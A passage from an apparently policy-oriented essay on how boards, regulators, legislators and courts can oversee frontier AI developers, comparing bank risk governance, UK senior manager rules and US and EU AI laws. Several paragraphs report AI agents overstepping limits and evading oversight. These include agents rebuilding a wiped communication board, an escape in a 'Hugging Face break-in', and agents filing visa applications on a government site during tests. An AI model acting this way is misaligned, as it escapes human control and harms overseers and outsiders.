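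But a bank that becomes more cautious may both reduce its risks and promote its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli ran tests suggesting that this could not explain the whole result, though they conceded that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner test of whether risk oversight reduces risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10bn in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50bn to have a chief risk officer as well. The paper compares banks the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It finds that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk. One test gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it,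 perhaps because executives felt safer taking risks once someone else was responsible for caution.

The two results are compatible if a risk officer's power matters more than the title. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a risk officer, while the index also reflected the officer's rank and pay. A chief executive who appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it can easily ignore that person. But powerful risk officers may mainly work at companies that were already cautious, in which case appointing one elsewhere would achieve little.

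Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with long-serving chief executives had weaker risk oversight, so the leaders who are hardest to challenge may be the least likely to face a strong risk officer. Banks that had suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their oversight afterwards any more than other banks did. A crisis therefore doesn't guarantee reform, though OpenAI and Anthropic may respond better to the breaches of 2026.

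An AI developer's risk officer should be able to stop a test or release, and only the directors should be able to dismiss the officer or set the officer's pay. OceanGate's engineering director, Tony Nissen, testified that he refused to approve a diving season, and the company dismissed him within months. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, later left the post vacant. A board can discourage executives from doing the same by banning major releases while the risk officer's post is vacant.

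### More independent directors

*Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) reports that stronger oversight can improve an overconfident leader's decisions without replacing him. It studies the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, together with new stock exchange rules that required more independent directors. An earlier version, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), reports that after these changes overconfident chief executives invested less, took less risk, paid higher dividends and made better acquisitions, and that their companies' operating performance and market value improved.

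*Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, two of the same researchers and a fourth colleague, reports a similar pattern in lawsuits. Overconfident senior executives were more likely to attract shareholder suits, and better governance reduced that risk.

These findings are encouraging, but Congress and the exchanges changed many rules at once, soon after the technology boom ended. Overconfident leaders may have cut back partly because they had been the most extravagant during the boom. Some of the improvement in reported performance could also reflect accounting choices.

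Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic can opt out of some of these rules because their founders control them, so the evidence applies best to executives with less control than Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. A founder can also meet the formal definition of independence by appointing friends or admirers to the board, as OceanGate's board of supposed experts suggests.

### Getting warnings past the chief executive

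Directors can meet regularly with the heads of safety and security without the chief executive, who then can't filter what the directors hear. The closest evidence comes from a 2012 study of banks, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officers reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but that merely having a risk committee made no difference.

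Private meetings between directors and staff are most useful when staff are afraid to speak to the leader, but fear doesn't seem to have been OpenAI's problem in the summer of 2026. Staff saw the warning signs but underestimated them, so directors would have needed a list of unresolved alerts as well as a chance to hear complaints. Boards should also choose some of the people they meet, because a founder can otherwise send only loyal managers. They should keep the names of critics private so that the founder cannot easily punish them.

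Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for encouraging employees to speak up. Its staff can anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to the official who oversees it, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that official to the board. xAI scored 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect employees from retaliation.

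Departing employees may speak more freely than current ones. A director or an outside lawyer could interview every senior researcher who leaves and send a full account to the board. Personnel staff are a poor choice to conduct these interviews because they usually report to managers the researcher may criticise. Such interviews might have alerted FTX's investors to the complaints of colleagues who left Alameda in 2018, or OceanGate's directors to the concerns of the engineering director who resigned over safety in 2023.

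Departing staff can exaggerate, and some are joining competitors, so a board should give more weight to a specific complaint when people who left at different times make it separately. Exit agreements that forbid criticism, like those OpenAI used until 2024, would make interviews with departing staff almost useless. Anthropic has promised not to impose terms that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

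### Outside investments and deferred pay

Directors also need to know when a leader could profit personally from a company decision. A board can require the chief executive to list all substantial investments, loans and outside roles each year, and exclude the executive from decisions that affect these interests. Sam Altman disclosed his stake in Helion and did not vote on its proposed deal with OpenAI, but colleagues who negotiate such a deal still know about their boss's stake, which could influence them. For large transactions, an independent director could lead the negotiations and ask an outside expert to check the price.

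Disclosure achieves little if nobody acts on it. WeWork's directors knew about Adam Neumann's property interests long before outside investors objected. A leader can also hide a stake through a relative or a private company, so the employment contract should make concealment grounds for dismissal.

Under deferred pay, a company withholds part of an executive's reward for several years and cancels it if serious problems emerge. The Financial Stability Board recommends that pay schemes encourage staff to stay within risk limits, but the bank studies above did not test deferral. Its effect may be modest. Suppose a manager will receive a $10m bonus for releasing a model with a 10% chance of serious failure. If failure cancels the bonus, its expected value is still $9m, which is a strong reason to release the model. The company would do better to pay no bonus until the model has passed tests that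 the manager did not choose.

A bonus matters even less to a founder with billions of dollars in shares. Those shares would lose value if the company failed, but sharing shareholders' interests doesn't necessarily make leaders careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, cited in Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to shareholders' interests did worse in the credit crisis.

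### A plan for removing the leader

A board can prepare a plan for removing its chief executive. The plan should name an interim leader who has agreed to serve and the people who would contact staff, investors and major suppliers. It should also set out how directors will check accusations and hear the chief executive's reply, and what they will tell the public. OpenAI's directors had no adequate plan when they removed Sam Altman in 2023, and even the first interim chief executive they appointed wanted him back.

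A board's plan for replacing the chief executive should include milder steps than dismissal, such as a leave of absence or a deadline for specific improvements. Because the board would also need the plan if the chief executive died or fell ill, directors could review it every year with the chief executive's knowledge. This would make it harder for a founder to present the plan as a plot.

Succession studies by Li and Tong and by Bereskin and Hsu suggest choosing an outsider when the strategy is the problem and an insider when only the leader is. Directors should therefore keep in touch with possible successors of both kinds.

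A board that removes the company's leader can't make employees accept the decision, but it can make a revolt less likely by arranging in advance for employee share sales and contracts for computing power to continue under new leadership. This wouldn't help directors at SpaceX, where only Musk can approve his own removal.

### What developers have promised in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows their findings on oversight at the five leading developers.

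| Developer | Risk governance overall | Risk oversight by directors | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |

A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 75% for risk governance. Most of the missing measures already exist somewhere in the industry, so companies can hardly excuse their low scores by saying that nobody knows how to do better. The equivalent figure for analysing and evaluating risk was only 39%, probably because researchers have not yet found good methods.

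The scores measure written promises, not conduct. Anthropic's scores also seem to be based on its safety policy from before the February 2026 rewrite. It scored high for having a risk officer because it has a "Responsible Scaling Officer" who approves decisions to train or deploy models. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make these decisions or challenge them, and it is hard for one person to do both.

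OpenAI's 90% score for board oversight is based on its Safety and Security Committee, which can examine the company's safety processes, review decisions and demand reports from executives. The board can then reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of staff who review the evidence on dangerous capabilities, but the company's leaders may decide without it.

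Sam Altman was a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when the company formed it in May 2024. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

On 9 September 2026 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. In his announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these numbers were subjective.

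Christiano's appointment partly answers the complaint that the directors who joined OpenAI's board after the 2023 crisis knew too little about AI safety. He has also publicly estimated the danger, which will make it harder for him to claim later that he didn't know about it. But the other committee members can outvote him, and the committee can correct only the decisions it hears about. Christiano said that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

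### Named decisions and a tested stop

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a way for outsiders to tell whether anyone at a developer can really refuse a dangerous step. Before each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who made the decision, and whether it could still stop or undo the result. Afterwards, it would add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary that protected objectors' names.

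A company that claims to have control would have to name a person, give the date the arrangement began, provide a number that others can check, and identify a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody had used or tested the stop, the company would have to say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after an objection, because a high number of emergency stops could mean either that supervisors were vigilant or that earlier work was poor.

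Each AI agent would also need a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, so that it did not keep running after people forgot why they had started it. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents built a new message board within days of staff wiping the old one. A rehearsal might have shown that deleting the board would not stop the agents communicating.

A developer could publish the names and the numbers without waiting for its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to have an internal supervisor who can stop specified actions and is paid from a fund that all the developers contribute to. They found no AI developer that had said who outside the company could stop any of its actions.

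Their case rests mainly on analogies with fifty older arrangements, from football referees to bank supervision, and they accept that governance theory does not prove their measures would work. One of their own examples shows that oversight can fail even when regulators have broad powers. Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used their strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

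A founder could also put his own name on every decision. At xAI, the record might then correctly name Musk, but still nobody could overrule him. A less candid leader could name a junior manager to take the blame. Even an honest system may make people too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge a decision by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, rather than by its outcome.

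### Does tight oversight slow useful bets?

Investors have good reasons to worry about measures like these. Overconfident leaders produced more and better patents in innovative industries, and an AI developer that waits for a committee may lose to a competitor that doesn't. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) used a theoretical model to show that some overconfidence can make a company more valuable by offsetting a chief executive's natural caution. But the benefit stops at a certain point, and overconfident leaders in the model also spend too little on gathering information. A risk officer can supply that information while leaving an ambitious leader in charge.

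The studies of listed companies give little sign that oversight generally ruins performance. Banks with stronger risk oversight earned a higher return on their assets, and companies with overconfident leaders became more valuable after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. These findings are weaker evidence about AI developers, which face faster competition and less familiar dangers than banks. An AI developer might also lose more than a profitable bank by turning down a strange new idea, because the idea could have become its most important product.

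Directors can limit delay by concentrating their review on decisions that are hard to reverse. Bonime-Blanc (2024), in *The OpenAI Governance Crisis*, quotes a Microsoft executive who called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later", and asks what happens when something cannot be fixed later. A developer can withdraw a new chatbot feature within hours, so managers can safely decide on it alone. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, deserves a slower review because people can keep copies forever.

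Inexperienced directors can do harm, as OpenAI's 2023 crisis showed. Experience alone does not prevent it, since Uber's seasoned investors tolerated serious problems for years. Inexperience is also common on banks' risk committees. In 69% of the yearly records that Ellul and Yerramilli studied, no independent member had worked in finance. A board can give its risk committee money to hire its own lawyers and engineers. It can also give directors smaller powers to use first, such as delaying a release for two weeks, because a mistaken delay does less damage than mistakenly dismissing a chief executive, which can lead staff to leave.

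Much of the value of oversight also doesn't show up in profits, because it goes to people outside the firm. Suppose a careful review would halve the 10% chance of failure in the invented example of a release. The firm's expected result would improve by $0.75bn, and the expected harm to outsiders would fall by $10bn. A board that counted only the firm's money would refuse to pay more than $0.75bn for a review worth $10.75bn to the firm and outsiders combined.

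## What legislators, regulators and courts can do

Governments can impose safety measures on every developer at once, including measures that a board or a controlling founder would refuse. One approach is to require anyone who runs a frontier AI developer to pass an official test of suitability. Another is to let the company choose its leader and regulate what the leader may do. No government appears to license AI executives, but Britain has long vetted senior bankers.

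### How Britain holds senior bankers responsible

Parliament designed the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to blame any one banker for decisions that committees had made. The regime covered banks from March 2016, insurers from December 2018 and about 48,000 other financial firms from December 2019. Before a firm appoints a chief executive, finance chief or head of risk, it must satisfy regulators that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. It also files a statement of the manager's responsibilities.

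If the firm later breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. Under a separate criminal offence, a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

UK regulators have rarely punished individuals under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices firms' behaviour, opened 37 investigations into individuals between 2016 and September 2020, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that the total had reached 64 by 2023, but only one investigation had led to a penalty and more than half were still open. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven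 years under SMCR* identifies the manager as Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter of complaint. In 2023 the FCA's partner, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined a second manager, the former technology chief of TSB, over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts.

A low number of penalties could mean that the threat of punishment deters managers or that they have little to fear. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. The long delays suggest that regulators find it hard to prove what a manager should have done, even with a written list of responsibilities.

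The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), proposes to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying regulators instead of waiting for approval. It would also remove the statutory requirement for a yearly check on less senior staff, which several firms called a formality. A minority of respondents warned that firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from a parent company. Managers would remain personally accountable, and the larger changes still need an act of Parliament.

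### Should AI executives need a licence?

Character is hard to judge in advance. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidates would make dangerous leaders, and an examiner rejects 80% of those five but also 10% of the others. The examiner would turn away four dangerous candidates and nine or ten safe ones, and still approve one dangerous candidate. Staley had passed the regulators' checks before he joined Barclays. Sam Bankman-Fried might have passed too in 2021, when many experienced people admired him.

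A test can uncover facts that a candidate would rather hide, such as a false statement to an official or an undisclosed business interest, but it is much less likely to reveal how large a risk that person will take five years later.

A government could also misuse the power to approve leaders by rejecting one who criticised it or keeping a friend in office. This is a real risk in the United States. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre have been told to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* adds that critics fear the centre might change or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring it more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about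 the centre. President Trump also lobbied Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, though Huang denies that he pressured them.

Britain reduces this danger by giving the decision to regulators outside government departments and letting rejected candidates appeal to a tribunal. That safeguard would be weaker in a country where the president can dismiss the regulator.

The third objection is that so few people can run an AI developer that governments should not turn any away. British firms told the Treasury that personal accountability puts off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. But approval is fairly quick. The FCA says regulators decided at least 94.7% of recent applications within two months. The shortage is also mostly of outstanding researchers, who would need a licence only if they wanted to run the company.

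Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, argues that safety should not depend on trusting any one person. In a 2024 article in The Economist, she and Tasha McCauley concluded from their time at OpenAI that self-governance cannot reliably withstand pressure to make a profit, and they called on governments to regulate. Their argument holds even if Altman was completely honest, because a trustworthy leader can misjudge a danger or hand over to someone worse.

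The case for copying the fitness test is therefore weak, but there is a better case for naming responsible executives. A law could require an AI developer to tell a regulator which executive is responsible for containing its agents and which is responsible for reporting escapes. After an accident, the regulator would ask whether that executive had taken reasonable steps, which is easier to judge than character. The power to ban executives would also let regulators remove a chief executive at those developers where shareholders cannot. A British regulator can remove a bank's chief executive even if that person owns every share.

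### Rules on developers' conduct

American and European legislators have regulated conduct. These are the main rules that affect how developers' leaders manage danger.

| Rule | Who must do what | From | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks; companies that sign the code also assign responsibility for them | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
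| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers must report serious incidents and not punish staff who warn of catastrophe; those with revenue above $500m must also publish a safety framework | January 2026 | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal checks, outside auditors and an independent board committee | End of 2026; committees by 31 January 2027 | None |

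The European code, published in July 2025, comes closest to the British model. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company can meet its commitment on responsibility by assigning oversight to a board committee or an independent body, and making an executive such as a chief risk officer responsible for monitoring serious risks. That executive may not also run research or product development, which would prevent a founder from giving the job to the person with the most to gain from a fast release. However, the code has no rule for settling disagreements between the founder and the risk officer.

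The code also calls for a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one include staff who feel able to challenge decisions, pay that doesn't reward excessive risk, and anonymous surveys on whether employees are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey might have alerted Uber's directors early to the company's harassment problem. But the EU can fine companies only for breaching the act itself, so it cannot fine one just because its employees are afraid to raise concerns.

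For a developer with yearly revenue of $40bn, Europe's maximum penalty would be $1.2bn, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation. A $1m fine would barely affect a decision to release a product worth billions. In California and New York, a public finding that a company broke the law may therefore deter its leaders more than the fine does.

### Protection for people who raise alarms

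To keep warnings from being lost, SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against an employee who reasonably believes that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and who reports this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

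Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. They must not send a report to any officer or director accused in it. David Lochridge had no such channel to OceanGate's directors in 2018.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer or a contractor who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also doesn't mention reports to the outside evaluators that developers have begun to give access to. New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

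A dispute at OpenAI shows why that omission matters. The company dismissed three employees in October 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, saying the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, an evaluator who depends on employees for leads will learn less if those employees think a conversation could get them fired.

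### Who audits the developers?

Most developers can still decide whether to hire an auditor. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares three state laws on frontier models, and only the Illinois one, SB 315, requires third-party audits. In June 2026, DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon.

California has since passed two laws that should increase the number of trustworthy auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to speed up work on both. Neither law seems to require developers to hire an auditor or to penalise those that don't.

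On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would change this. They would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and allow it to cap the use of AI to design better AI. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, but legislators still have to pass the plan.

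The White House has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of directors receives both sets of findings and must make sure that managers fix any problems. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies later set deadlines of the end of 2026 for the teams and auditors and 31 January 2027 for the committees' first meetings.

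The accord lets auditors bypass the chief executive, which improves on OceanGate's arrangements and on much of what AI developers had promised before. But the government does not appoint the auditors or specify how they should test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings can presumably hire another. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder can also replace any director on the "independent" committee.

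### Federal evaluators and the odds in Congress

Several proposals in Washington would give outsiders legal access to AI companies, or at least to their testing. Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products (Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent verifiers, and would impose penalties of up to $1m per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Another bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, extendable by another 30 (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

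Evaluators who work inside a company every day may notice a problem weeks before formal auditors would, but they can also become too friendly with the people they evaluate. Paying them through a government levy on all developers would make them less dependent on any one company's goodwill than the voluntary arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic do.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing stricter duties of the same kind. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now proposes to override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

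None of these proposals had become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and Trump has said existing powers are adequate.

### Inquiries into the 2026 breaches

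Existing rules may not cover the accidents that made legislators act. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty under that law to report the break-in, the worst known escape of the year.

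The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20m a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. OpenAI's agents were running on an unreleased model during a test.

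The federal government's response has come mainly from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October and gave 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, says it is considering compulsory incident reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a case he cited, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. That principle is sensible, but the task force advises the president and cannot impose penalties.

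The new Congress and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may uncover more information. Incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about the number of subpoenas to come. A subpoena or court order could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages from before the July break-in, which would be more useful than another hearing at which chief executives repeat prepared statements.

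### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Two state officials have already gone further into one company's governance than any AI law does. OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, before it reorganised in October 2025. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent was about to exchange its existing rights for a stake in a new for-profit company. Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions:

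- **Control:** The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- **Safety decisions:** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- **Power to stop:** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.
- **Separate directors:** Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
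- **Notice:** OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. In the hypothetical release that could cost outsiders $200bn, OpenAI's directors could not justify the danger by citing the $10bn gain. A determined director could still argue that OpenAI needs the money from the release to pursue its mission.

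The requirement for separate directors is modest, because the two boards can still largely overlap. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September, about six weeks before the deadline, so his appointment may have been how OpenAI met the requirement. Speaking for himself and not the board, Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the world should probably slow AI development now. His view differs from the one Altman gave Politico in October, which suggests the requirement has brought in at least one director who might refuse Altman something.

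Jennings and Bonta had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity. They could not have set such terms for xAI or Meta.

### Directors' duties in court

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company, and Delaware courts hear many of the most important cases. For decades these suits almost always failed because shareholders had to show that directors acted in bad faith. Directors are liable only if they made no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring the company, or knowingly ignored the system's warnings.

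*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim more realistic. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people and forced the company to stop production. Shareholders obtained the board's records and found no committee for food safety, no rule that managers report problems to directors, and no regular discussion of the subject. Managers had received alarming test results for years. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

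Containing dangerous models is arguably as central to a frontier AI developer as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. A board that never asked for reports on escaped agents would have a weak defense, but a board with a safety committee and regular reports would probably win, even if the reports left out the incident that mattered. The decision therefore gives boards more reason to set up reporting systems than to make them work well.

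In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty to officers, ruling in a case about McDonald's that they must watch for serious problems within their own area and report them upwards. Shareholders alleged that the company's former head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The suit later failed, but the principle matters at AI developers because the warnings at OpenAI in 2026 apparently did not reach the top of the company. An executive who deliberately withholds such warnings from directors can now be sued personally, though one who honestly misjudges them should be safe.

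These suits have two large limitations. First, any damages usually go to the company and cover only its own loss. In the invented example, directors might be liable for the firm's $5bn loss but not for the outsiders' $200bn. Second, people outside the company cannot sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its purpose, because Delaware gives that right only to shareholders with a large enough stake.

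Courts rarely punish directors for a lawful business gamble that goes wrong, but they are much stricter with directors who knowingly let a company break the law. New AI laws can therefore have an effect beyond their small fines. If a statute requires a developer to report model escapes, a board that knowingly lets managers hide one risks a lawsuit as well as a penalty.

### Founders' votes remain almost untouched

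None of these AI laws limits how many votes a founder may hold. Europe's code calls for companies to assign oversight but does not specify who may elect or dismiss the overseers. In 2025, Delaware made its law more favorable to controlling shareholders by giving their deals with their own companies more protection from lawsuits and narrowing investors' access to internal records.

In 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule to stop listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights. An appeal court struck it down in 1990, holding that Congress had left the subject mostly to the states and had not given the commission power over it. Stock exchanges then adopted similar limits, but these still let founders keep supervoting shares when their company goes public, as Mark Zuckerberg and Musk did.

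Banking law offers a model for doing more. Anyone who wants to hold 10% or more of the votes in a British bank needs regulators' approval, and regulators consider the buyer's reputation as well as their finances. A similar rule for AI developers would raise the same objections as a licence for executives, and would probably come too late to screen founders who already hold their votes. A time limit on supervoting shares would avoid judging anyone's character, but even the seven years that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends is a very long time in this industry.

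Legislators could instead let founders keep their votes but take particular decisions away from them. If California's proposed shutdown power became law, an order to turn off a model would bind Musk however many votes he held. The power would make more difference at xAI, where Musk alone has the final say, than at OpenAI, where a committee of the nonprofit's directors can already halt a release.
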